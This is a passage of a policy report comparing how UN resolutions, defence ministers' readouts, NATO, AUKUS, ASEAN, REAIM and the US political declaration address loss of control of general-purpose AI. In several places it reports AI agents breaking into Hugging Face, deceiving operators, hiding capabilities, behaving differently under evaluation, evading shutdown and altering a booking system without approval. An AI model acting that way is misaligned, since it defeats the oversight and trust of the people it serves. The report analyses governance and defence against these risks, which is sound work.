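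Governments with quite different aims objected to the word "responsible". The resolution's sponsors want armed forces to use AI responsibly. According to the automatic transcript, Russia's delegate complained that the draft required such use to be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy, and said the laws of war do not contain these criteria. He also thought it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks, since AI in weapons could reduce errors and miscalculation. Iran considered the notion of responsible use ambiguous and selective. Mexico voted for the resolution but objected that its drafters had decided what "responsible" meant before states could discuss it.

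"Reliable and trustworthy" is the part of this vocabulary closest to alignment, and the standard applies to military systems that aren't weapons. A model that deceived its operators would fail it, but so would one that crashed or gave wrong answers. Nobody who spoke on the draft suggested that the words referred to a system with aims of its own.

Mexico and Egypt wanted more specific language on human control. Mexico regretted the "resistance" to clear references to significant human control. Egypt, which had helped to prepare the draft, warned against referring to human control in a "thinned out manner" when lives are at stake, and wanted clear definitions of judgment, control and use. Both requests concerned people's authority over military AI. If these met resistance in 2025, a clause on misaligned general-purpose models would have been unlikely to be accepted.

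### Why the United States changed sides

The American delegate told the Committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate said the resolution might lead to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American "war fighters". This explanation has little to do with any particular risk, and "control" here has a third meaning, the UN's authority over states.

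The United States objected specifically to only two paragraphs, both of which treat human rights law as relevant to military AI. Its delegate also praised the American armed forces' own rules on autonomy and ethics and welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. These remarks suggest that the United States objected to the UN as the forum. They do not show what the administration thought about AI systems escaping control, and the vote is far from enough evidence to conclude that it dismissed that danger.

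The administration's other votes support this reading. Bjertén and Varella point out that in the same session the United States voted against texts on an arms race in outer space and on disarmament and development that had previously passed without a vote. It also cast the only vote against the resolution on the nuclear test-ban treaty. Those votes follow the change of president more closely than any change in AI. Klare adds another motive, President Trump's wish to win a "race" for global dominance in AI. The two explanations are compatible, but the change of president accounts for more of the votes.

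The practical effect was that the home of OpenAI left the UN's main discussion of military AI after its first year.

### What states told the Secretary-General

The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 was meant to give that discussion a factual basis. It received 31 submissions from states, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues take this difference as a sign that states had more developed views on autonomous weapons. Other contributors listed in the contents of the United Nations edition include the International Committee of the Red Cross, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the research project AutoNorms.

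The table compares the report's main concerns, as Bruun and colleagues summarise them, with the risks in the autonomous weapons resolution and those Klare relays from the Geneva exchange of June 2026. A dash means the item is absent from that column's source.

| Risk | Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | Secretary-General's report, June 2025 (Bruun and colleagues) | Geneva exchange, June 2026 (Klare) |
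|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Escalation of conflicts | Unintended escalation | Unintended escalation |
| Miscalculation | Yes | Yes | – |
| Arms race | Yes | – | – |
| Lower threshold for conflict | Yes | – | – |
| Wrong hands | Spread to unauthorised recipients and non-state actors | Malicious use | – |
| Inequality between states | – | Deepening technological asymmetries | – |
| Harm to civilians | Humanitarian crises | Hostilities in densely populated areas | Unnecessary civilian casualties |
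| Speed | – | Less time for targeting decisions | Less time for informed human judgment |
| Technical failure | – | Malfunctions and unintended consequences, as things to prevent | Errors and malfunctions |
| Loss of human control | – | Yes, especially in the use of force | – |
| Misalignment or general-purpose models | – | – | – |

When the UN texts widened their scope from autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole, they added concerns about speed, malfunction and loss of human control. Arms races and the lower threshold for conflict no longer appear in the summaries, although individual submissions may well have covered them. The change makes sense because commanders who use AI for advice have to worry about bad or hurried advice, while a resolution on weapons can concentrate on who has them and how they affect the balance between states.

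The most important item here is loss of human control, which the Secretary-General, António Guterres, repeated among his own conclusions, so it was more than one contributor's remark. The word "especially", applied to the use of force, implies that some of the concern was about other activities, which could include planning or intelligence work by a system that its operators no longer direct. Bruun and colleagues don't attribute the point to any particular state or report how control would be lost. The phrase could cover people delegating too much to a machine, trusting it too readily or having too little time to check it, as well as a system that resists its operators.

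The summary uses "unintended" twice, once with escalation and once with consequences. The challenges it describes include neither misalignment nor general-purpose models as a source of danger, though any one of the 49 submissions could have raised either without affecting the summary. The report lists the Bletchley Declaration, which has a sentence on AI control and human intent, among existing initiatives. This reference is the clearest connection between the First Committee's work and the frontier safety summits, though it is a weak one.

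Resolution 80/58 refers to loss of human control indirectly. The Assembly convened the Geneva exchanges for states to discuss the "observations and conclusions" in the Secretary-General's report, and loss of human control was one of them. Mexico's and Egypt's complaints suggest that the sponsors were reluctant to go much further in the resolution.

In their submissions, many states wanted governance to address how armed forces apply AI and not the technology itself. This principle does more to exclude general-purpose AI than the choice of words does. The preference is understandable, since states don't want a disarmament body to regulate software that hospitals and shops also use. But a rule about military applications applies only once an armed force gives a system a task, so it would not cover the models that broke into Hugging Face, which had no military task.

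States also asked for rules that cover the whole life of a system, including its design, development and procurement. Such rules would partly fill the gap, because an armed force that followed them would have to ask a supplier how a model behaved in testing, and might learn that it tended to work around restrictions. The submissions also call for "clear operational boundaries", traceability and guardrails against harm, which would be useful against a misaligned model even if they were meant for ordinary faults. These measures would cover only models that the armed force bought.

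In 2025, the Dutch delegate told the Committee that AI "can protect civilians and prevent wars" in the right hands and can do the opposite in the wrong hands. The speech, published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, presents the risk as a matter of who holds the technology. That framing leaves out systems outside anyone's control. It is one passage in a short speech, but the Dutch government had led on the subject for two years.

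### The Geneva exchange of June 2026

On 15–17 June 2026, states held the first UN meeting devoted to military AI in general, which the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes presentations by officials and academics on two main kinds of system. One was targeting software such as Maven, which American forces had used to help find targets in Iran during air strikes from February to April that year. The other was decision-support software, which recommends courses of action to commanders.

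These examples brought the discussion closer to general-purpose AI than the weapons talks usually get. A system that recommends actions can shape an operation without firing a weapon, and long before anyone picks a target. Participants mainly feared that faster decisions would leave less time for informed human judgment and multiply the effects of AI errors and malfunctions, leading to escalation or needless civilian deaths. Some also warned about AI in nuclear command.

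Slower procedures, better training and fewer automated steps would give people more time to check a recommendation. These measures would help less if the system misled the person checking, and nothing in Klare's account suggests that participants discussed that case.

Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. States agreed on little except that further talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested using the following months to prepare options for the General Assembly. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to write a factual summary for the First Committee.

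The meeting ended less than a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so delegates had no public case of that kind to discuss. The Committee's provisional timetable for the autumn session set 15 October 2026 as the deadline for drafts and 30 October to 6 November for the votes, with the Assembly expected to act on the Committee's texts in early December. Any successor to resolution 80/58 in that session would be the first in the series that its sponsors could draft knowing about the incident. Earlier texts already used "human control" for decisions on force, so that phrase alone would be little evidence that a new text addressed loss of control. A sentence about stopping or containing an AI system, whatever its purpose, would be new.

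### Between the military and civilian tracks

The UN's work on AI outside the First Committee covers general-purpose AI to some extent. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, on terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports on evidence, and the dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss policy. Bruun and colleagues list human oversight and safe, trustworthy AI among the dialogue's subjects.

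Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, as does the Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe AI. Bruun and colleagues describe a "clear separation" at the UN between military uses and the challenges of civilian AI. The separation is defensible because states that would never discuss their weapons with companies and campaigners can discuss health care or education with them, and a civilian forum can make progress while arms control is stalled.

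Russia used the same boundary in a draft resolution on AI that the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-authored the draft, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). That article and *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, report that the draft explicitly excludes military applications and is mostly about access to the technology and its concentration in a few companies and countries. The dispute over control of AI was about which countries would have it. Both accounts rely on Russia's deputy ambassador, who attributes the Western votes against the draft to technology sharing and development.

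The boundary between the military and civilian tracks works well enough if an AI system's use determines which track handles it. The First Committee would handle a model that plans a bombing raid, and the civilian track would handle the same model in a tax office. But a model that escapes control may cross from one track to the other without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a company's agents got into a foreign air force's logistics network during a civilian test. The air force would immediately treat this as a security matter, but the incident would fit badly under "artificial intelligence in the military domain" because no armed force would have used AI. The scientific panel could explain how the agents came to do it, but its mandate would discourage it from examining what they did inside the air force's network.

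The July incident was easier to assign to a UN body because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both civilian companies, and the scientific panel examined it. The UN body that has written most plainly about loss of control therefore has a remit that excludes military AI. A disarmament delegate is still free to quote its report in the First Committee, whose title covers international security as well as disarmament and where any state can propose a draft. Mandates and habit keep the two subjects separate, but a determined sponsor could get around them.

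The United States would still be opposed, and its opposition extends to both tracks. It stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025. When the Assembly approved the scientific panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted no, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN body on the security of information and communications technology, may be a better forum for dealing with an escaped AI model than either AI track. The First Committee agreed without a vote to set it up in 2025, on the same day as the military AI vote. The United States joined the consensus, despite complaints about cost and about references to gender and development in the underlying report. The body was due to begin work in 2026 and to hold a five-day session in most years.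 Its remit already covers intrusions into computer networks, and it doesn't need to settle whether the software involved was military.

The forum's drawback is that it aims to promote responsible behaviour by states, and the agents at Hugging Face acted for no state. Iran complained in 2025 that the working group behind the new body had neglected the responsibility of private companies whose platforms have effects abroad. Iran had its own reasons for complaining, but the gap it described applies to this case. To use the forum, other governments would have to ask what a state owes them when a company on its territory loses control of a model. For the companies most likely to build such a model, that state would often be the United States, which has told the UN that it will accept no outside control over AI.

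## Readouts of defence ministers' meetings, military talks and alliances

When the United States voted against the UN's resolution on military AI in 2025, its delegate welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. Defence ministries hold many such talks, with both rivals and allies. The texts they publish afterwards are mostly short and deal mainly with ships, bases and equipment, so a subject may be missing only for lack of room.

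### The sample

The sample covers six occasions from July 2024 to November 2026. Two produced documents about AI. These are the public summary of NATO's revised AI strategy and a joint statement on AI in defence from the ministers of ASEAN (2025), the association of Southeast Asian states. Two were meetings of the defence ministers of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025) gives the joint statement from one, and the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026) gives an Australian account of the other. The remaining two were talks between American and Chinese officers in November 2026. The evidence for these talks is short press accounts of what the governments published.

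| Date | Parties | AI in the text? | In what connection? | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | NATO | Yes | Adopting and testing military AI; adversaries' use of it | No |
| 26 February 2025 | ASEAN defence ministers | Yes | Responsible use, arms race, overdependence, shared know-how | No |
| 11 December 2025 | AUKUS defence ministers | No | – | No |
| 30 May 2026 | AUKUS defence ministers | No | – (undersea drones, without the word AI) | No |
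| 2–3 November 2026 | US and Chinese armed forces, on crisis communications | No, in either side's account | – | No |
| 18–20 November 2026 | US and Chinese armed forces, on maritime safety | No, in the Chinese account | – | No |

AI comes up on two of the six occasions, and loss of control on none. The fairer count is zero out of two, because ministers who left out AI altogether were never going to discuss one particular way it might fail. Both texts that mention AI are devoted to it, and nothing published from the four meetings with wider agendas mentions it.

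The sample of six is small and not random. It leaves out Russia–China joint statements, NATO's summit declarations, the joint meetings of US foreign and defence ministers with their counterparts from Japan, South Korea and Australia, and nearly all US–China readouts before November 2026. The counts are not evidence of whether those texts name the loss of control of advanced AI.

### US–China military talks

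The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, where American and Chinese officers discuss how to keep incidents from getting out of hand, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. According to the American readout, relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides agreed that practical communication measures were important for reducing risk and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis. China's defence ministry gave its account ten days later, in answer to a question about military contacts. In Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson, Chen Xi, says the two sides discussed how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed, strengthen communication and avoid miscalculation.

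Neither side mentioned AI. Their accounts are consistent but differ in emphasis. The Americans wrote about channels and speed, while Chen spoke about the wider relationship and hoped that the United States would help to "properly manage differences".

This omission is more interesting than most because Trump and Xi had agreed at their Washington summit in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Less than six weeks later, the officers who work on military crises met, and neither government reported that they had discussed AI incidents. Chen's reference to what the presidents had agreed could include the AI channel, but it could just as well mean only the summit's other agreements. More likely, the two governments handle AI incidents and military crises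 separately, much as the UN does with civilian and military AI.

If escaped AI agents damaged a military network, though, officers would probably use the military line. Neither account indicates that the two sides have prepared for such a call.

The maritime talks are a less surprising case, because AI would have been out of place there, except perhaps in connection with drones. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, then agreed an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) relays a Chinese analyst's warning about "unintended incidents" between the two armed forces. The phrase matches one of the nine search terms, but the analyst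 meant encounters at sea.

On the last day of those talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). So the two countries did discuss military AI that week, but the discussion was between their leaders.

Earlier contacts add little, partly because one of the most obvious meetings never took place. Lloyd Austin, then the American defence secretary, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in April 2024. Robertson's *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (2024) describes this as one of many such conversations. That November the Chinese minister declined a meeting, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). The news came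 three days after Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the leaders' agreement on military AI did not guarantee that their defence ministers would talk.

Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, met Dong Jun, the Chinese minister, in Kuala Lumpur at the end of October 2025. TRT World's *US vows to 'stoutly defend' interests* quotes Hegseth raising concerns about Chinese activity around Taiwan, while Dong wanted the United States to "act and speak prudently" on the subject. The next day, Hegseth wrote on X that they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise", according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. In the quoted parts of the Chinese statement, Dong wants more communication but doesn't mention new channels. Hegseth's phrase is broad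 enough to cover an AI incident, but none of the quotations mentions AI. Since journalists choose what to quote, the full statements might mention it, so this meeting is not in the count.

The Chinese defence ministry is willing to discuss AI. In September 2026 Defence Minister Dong Jun opened the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, by calling for "security dialogues in areas such as artificial intelligence, outer space and the deep sea". Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight* attributes to him a worry that armed forces will misuse AI, not that they will lose control of it. The United States sent Cynthia Carras, its defence official for China, to the forum, and she also represented it at the crisis talks in November. The American delegation almost certainly knew about Dong's proposal.

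### NATO's revised AI strategy

NATO goes further towards addressing general-purpose AI than anyone else in the sample. It adopted its first AI strategy in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and issued a revised version at its Washington summit in July 2024. Breaking Defense reported in *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) that the alliance had not released the full document at the time and that the public summary gave few details. If the summary doesn't mention loss of control, the full document still may.

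The allies begin with generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, and consider it vital for NATO to use such technologies "as soon as possible" where they apply. They then distinguish narrow AI from multi-purpose "frontier or foundation AI models", which they say carry different risks from narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their glossary, but the UN's 2025 resolutions on nuclear command and autonomous weapons do not.

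The allies don't explain what the different risks are. They then list related problems: a possible shortage of public training data, the energy use of large models, accountability in teams of people and machines, and the difficulty of using civilian products in military settings. None of these clearly covers a model that works against its users.

A later sentence comes closer to naming loss of control: "Safety concerns arising from emerging AI technologies are significant, particularly for military use." The allies have already counted frontier models among the emerging technologies, so they are in effect acknowledging that the most capable general-purpose systems may be unsafe in military use. But the sentence appears under a heading about interference by adversaries and their use of AI. The next paragraph is about disinformation, and the proposed remedy is for NATO to promote responsible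 behaviour through international norms. "Safety concerns" could include loss of control, but nothing in the surrounding text suggests that it does.

The 2024 summary also lists six principles of responsible use that the allies endorsed in 2021, including "governability". The word suggests that people can direct a system and stop it if necessary, which would be close to what AI safety researchers mean by control. But the summary doesn't define the principle or connect it with the new models that prompted the revision. A sentence applying governability to frontier models might have met the lower bar for naming loss of control.

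The allies do propose facilities to test whether military AI is safe to use under a variety of conditions, and they want to understand public and private "AI safety bodies" better. Some of those bodies study loss of control, as South Korea's institute does, so the subject could reach NATO through its testers even though its leaders left it out. The allies also want their use of AI to reflect the General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI", probably the 2024 resolution on safe AI, which deals only with non-military uses. The reference is odd for a military alliance, but it shows that the allies looked to the civilian debate for ideas about safety.

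The systems covered include general-purpose AI. The failures described are mostly misuse by adversaries, with some unspecified safety concerns. The commitments are to adopt AI faster, test it, and monitor how it develops.

### AUKUS and undersea drones

The Australian Submarine Agency's account of the AUKUS ministers' meeting in May 2026 is more typical of what defence ministers publish. Most of it is about Pillar I of the partnership, which is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, rather than Pillar II, which covers other advanced technology. The ministers discussed a plan for Australia to buy three American submarines already in service, arrangements for American and British submarines to operate from a base in Western Australia, and the billions of dollars Australia is spending on shipyards.

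Under Pillar II, the ministers announced one project, to develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery from 2027. The vehicles are meant to protect cables and other seabed infrastructure, gather intelligence, carry out strikes, and help hunt submarines and mines. The announcement does not use the word AI. However, InnovationAus' *AUKUS Pillar II* lists "artificial intelligence and autonomy" among the eight technologies that the partners have agreed to develop, and a vehicle that operates under water with little contact with its operators needs some autonomy. The project very likely involves AI, and the ministers apparently saw no need to discuss it separately.

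A drone that can carry out strikes raises a question about human control over the use of force, but the published text doesn't address it. The text has even less to do with control of general-purpose AI. The ministers commit to delivering equipment and don't name any way the technology might fail.

The AUKUS defence ministers' previous joint statement, from December 2025, is only a few paragraphs long. In the version published by the Australian Department of Defence, the ministers want to accelerate Pillar II with a focus on "near-term warfighting objectives". That focus made them unlikely to mention loss of control, a risk that many experts still consider remote. When Australian officials talk about trusting AI, they seem to have the battlefield in mind. After one AUKUS trial, a senior defence official, Hugh Jeffrey, spoke of fielding "robust and trustworthy AI in complex and contested environments".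 An AI system that keeps working while an enemy jams or deceives it would meet that description, and might do so even if nobody had checked its goals.

### ASEAN's defence ministers on AI

The ASEAN defence ministers issued a separate statement on AI at their retreat in Penang. ASEAN lists four risks of military AI: an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict. All but overdependence also appear in the UN's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

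Overdependence is somewhat related to loss of control. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research counts people passively ceding control as part of the problem, and an armed force that could no longer plan or supply itself without AI would have ceded a good deal of it. But the ministers don't explain the term, and they may only have meant that officers should keep their ordinary skills, so it is a stretch to count it as naming loss of control.

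When the ministers write about control, they want safeguards that include "human judgement and control over the use of force". This concern is only about weapons. They also promise to ensure that accountability and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", which is nearly the same wording that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has agreed.

The commitments are mostly about acquiring AI. The ministers want to close the technological gaps between their countries through training, joint research and technology transfer. For governments that fear being left behind, having too little AI is the more pressing problem, so they understandably give it more space.

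The ministers also encourage the expert working groups they run with outside partners, including China and the United States, to take up AI. This is a smaller commitment, but it could matter more for loss of control because one of the groups deals with cyber security. AI agents that break into networks would be a natural subject for that group, and Chinese and American officers could discuss them there without creating a new forum.

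### Guidance from security agencies

The security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, have issued joint guidance that names unintended behaviour by AI agents. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is far more explicit than anything in the table, but it belongs outside the sample because it is technical advice and not the product of a dialogue. Six agencies wrote it, including the National Security Agency, which is part of the US defence department. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) announced it on 1 May, more than two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

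The guidance mainly covers agents built on large language models, so it concerns general-purpose AI. Under the heading "Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", the agencies warn that an agent may find a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but defeats the purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates because they require a restart.

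They go on to deception. Some AI systems, they write, have hidden their capabilities or intentions, and an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained. They warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which is a problem for the test centres that NATO wants to rely on. And agents may ignore their system-level instructions in order to achieve an objective. The agencies recommend a long list of measures, many of which would make sense against a misaligned system:

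- let people monitor an agent as it works and interrupt it
- require human approval for high-impact actions, and never let the agent decide when approval is necessary
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges
- compare an agent's current goals with the approved ones, to catch any drift
- test regularly whether agents can get round their safeguards, including human reviewers
- build in ways to contain an agent and return to an earlier, safe version

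The guidance doesn't use the phrase "loss of control", but it meets the lower standard for naming it, because the agencies insist that people must be able to stop a general-purpose system and describe how such a system might resist. The possible failures also clearly include systems that act on aims nobody gave them. A strict reader could still object that the agencies never consider a case in which control is impossible to regain. They also use the term "rogue agents" mainly for agents that an attacker has compromised, which is a different problem.

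The agencies can be this direct partly because they treat the subject as ordinary computer security, which lets them write about small cases of misalignment without taking a position on human extinction. They advise organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described, under the "goal misalignment" heading, an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system without approval so that its user could reserve classes early, and had removed another customer from a waiting list.

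Agencies from all three AUKUS governments co-wrote the paper, yet their defence ministers met in Singapore four weeks after its publication without mentioning AI. The ministers' silence is therefore better explained by a division of labour than by ignorance. Technical agencies deal with how AI systems fail, and ministers deal with what to build and buy. Their aims can conflict. In 2024, NATO's members, three of which belong to the Five Eyes, wanted to use generative AI as soon as possible. Two years later, the agencies advised organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The two texts concern partly different systems, but an officer could find it hard to follow both.

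Guidance is still no substitute for a dialogue. The agencies address organisations that build, buy or run AI agents, and they can publish whatever the five partners agree on without asking China or Russia. This lets them be candid, but no rival government has accepted their description of the risk or promised anything in return. The advice might stop an agent from escaping in Australia or the UK, but if one escaped anyway and reached a Chinese network, the guidance would give the governments involved no way to discuss it.

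## The summits on military AI and the US political declaration

The REAIM summits on responsible military AI need much wider agreement than the Five Eyes guidance did. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series to bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Each summit has ended with a non-binding text for states to endorse: the Call to Action (The Hague, February 2023), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024) and Pathways to Action (A Coruña, Spain, February 2026). Pathways to Action contains the phrase "loss of control" and mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it is the military text so far that seems most likely to refer to the loss of control of general-purpose AI.

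### The texts of 2023 and 2024

The Call to Action published at the first summit (REAIM, 2023) acknowledges that military AI carries risks "many of which we cannot foresee to date". The risks it names include unreliable systems, unclear liability, unintended consequences and unintended escalation. It doesn't use the word "control". It says that humans are to remain responsible and accountable for decisions. It also says that states should ensure oversight while "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", which is a useful concession because someone with ten seconds to check a recommendation can't supervise much.

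The governments also acknowledged that most AI development happens in the civilian sector, so armed forces depend on what companies build. This is the closest the Call to Action comes to discussing general-purpose AI, and it does not address how the technology might fail.

Wopke Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, told the closing session that "we are in time to keep AI from spiraling out of control", according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). He may only have meant that governments still had time to write rules. The Call to Action contains nothing similar, so his remark can't be attributed to the governments that endorsed the document.

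The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) uses "control" in several senses. Under it, states should keep human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons, in the same wording as the three-power pledge of 2022. They should take measures "that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force", a phrase that the ASEAN defence ministers used almost word for word five months later. They should also set up "control and security measures" to stop irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful military AI, where "control" means restricting access. None of these senses refers to control over a general-purpose system that acts against its operators.

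The Blueprint's list of dangers is longer than the first summit's and covers design flaws, biased data, misuse, arms races, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. States also want safeguards against "malfunctions or unintended consequences". The examples given are biases in data and algorithms, though a misaligned model could also have unintended consequences.

The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which hosted the third summit, says the Blueprint sets out principles to ensure "meaningful human control", but the Blueprint doesn't contain that phrase. States in the autonomous weapons talks have disputed the phrase for years, so the ministry's description makes the agreement sound stronger than it is.

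The table sets the two earlier texts beside REAIM's Pathways to Action.

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks named | Unreliability, unclear liability, unintended consequences, escalation | Design flaws, bias, misuse, arms race, miscalculation, escalation, lower threshold for conflict | Miscalculation, bias, loss of control, escalation, cyber threats, manipulation of data and models |
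| Risks nobody can yet specify | Many risks that states "cannot foresee" | "Unforeseeable risks" | Emergent behaviours; advances that outpace assurance |
| Role of humans | Responsibility for decisions; oversight | Responsibility; appropriate involvement; judgement and control over the use of force | Accountability; AI should support human judgement, not replace it |
| Nuclear weapons | Absent | Human control and involvement | Absent |
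| AGI and superintelligence | Absent | Absent | Each named once |
| Ability to stop a misbehaving system | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Research | Impact of AI; teams of humans and machines | Explainability and traceability | Interpretability and robustness |

No text from the three summits covers stopping a misbehaving system. The only text from these years that does came from the United States.

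### The US declaration and its deactivation clause

The State Department announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. Both are non-binding lists of good practice for armed forces.

In the February version, printed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states should design and engineer military AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The November version, reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), is weaker. States should adopt "appropriate safeguards" against failures, and deactivation is only an example of how a state might respond.

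Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on the November text paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, an adviser at the US Department of Defense, helped develop the text. They explain that the clause applies to "any and all military AI capabilities", a term that includes systems for finance, payroll, recruitment and intelligence. The clause therefore applies even where no weapon is involved, and it would cover a general-purpose model as soon as an armed force adopted one.

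The US political declaration's provision on deactivating systems that show "unintended behavior" is closer to preventing loss of control than anything in the REAIM texts, although the State Department never used the phrase "loss of control" or mentioned general-purpose models. Unintended behavior includes misalignment as well as ordinary bugs, and operators who can reliably switch a system off don't need to know which one is the cause.

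The Declaration's safeguards depend on being able to deactivate a system. The Five Eyes guidance of 2026 describes agents that might misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, but the Declaration makes no provision for a system that resists, and it does not require a person to do the deactivating. Steene and Jenks' example of a good safeguard is the automatic self-destruct system on a space-launch vehicle, which they prefer to manual monitoring because it reacts much faster. That works for a rocket because engineers can specify in advance what "off course" means. The equivalent would be far harder to specify for an agent that plans supplies or summarises intelligence, and a state might end up relying on a second AI system to judge the first.

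Another of the November measures may do more to constrain general-purpose AI. Under it, states should ensure that military AI has "explicit, well-defined uses". Steene and Jenks warn that vaguer uses make unintended functions and outcomes more likely. A model that can do many kinds of task fits this rule badly, but an armed force could still comply by approving the model for a few specified jobs and blocking the rest. This would reduce the model's opportunities to do harm. However, the rule, like the UN's texts on military AI, would not cover a company's own models.

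The clause probably derives from the Pentagon's own principles for AI. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a legal commentary, reports that the Department of Defense adopted five principles in 2020, including "governability", and that NATO's are substantially similar. NATO's 2024 public summary does not define governability, but the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system is a natural reading of the term.

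The commentary also quotes an official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, who called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The campaign wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and saw a voluntary American text as an attempt to undermine one. This complaint about the Declaration's form is reasonable, but it has little bearing on whether the deactivation clause is sensible.

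Apart from the deactivation clause, the main change between the versions was the removal of a pledge on nuclear weapons. Under the February version, states would keep human control and involvement for all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this a "cardinal proposal". The November version dropped both this pledge and a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Steene and Jenks don't discuss either deletion.

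States quickly endorsed the weaker version. The legal commentary, published at the end of October 2023, reported no endorsing states. On 1 November, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced 32, and *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) gives 47 later that month. There were 54 by the endorsing states' first meeting in March 2024, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin, 2024). American officials may have weakened the text to attract these governments, though the sequence of events doesn't prove it.

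### Four passages in Pathways to Action

Most of Pathways is about putting earlier principles into practice. Four of its 28 paragraphs bear on loss of control.

In paragraph 1, the endorsing states see a need for a better shared understanding of the risks AI may present in the military domain, "including miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation". The phrase "loss of control" appears without the qualifier "human" or any reference to force, so the sentence plausibly covers planning and logistics software as well as weapons. The UN resolutions on nuclear command and autonomous weapons don't contain the phrase.

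The states don't explain who loses control of what. They could mean that a commander loses control of a drone, a crisis, or decisions that staff have handed to a machine, or that a model evades its operators. The neighbouring items in the list don't clarify this, because miscalculation is usually a human error, bias is a property of a system, and escalation happens between states. The states propose shared understanding as the remedy, which suggests that they had not settled on a meaning themselves.

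Only paragraph 11 names AGI. It concerns AI assurance, the work of testing a system and gathering evidence that it is reliable and secure. The states want to address cyber threats and tampering with models while anticipating "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods", including AGI "or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses humans, whereas the later American use of the word refers to AI in general.

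The states' worry is serious because a clean test result stops being reassuring if an AI system becomes more capable than the people and tools that check it. AI safety researchers share this worry, partly because a system might behave well only while it is being tested. But the states describe a failure of testing. An AGI could outpace every available test and still be obedient, and the states don't suggest that it might have aims of its own or that people might be unable to stop it.

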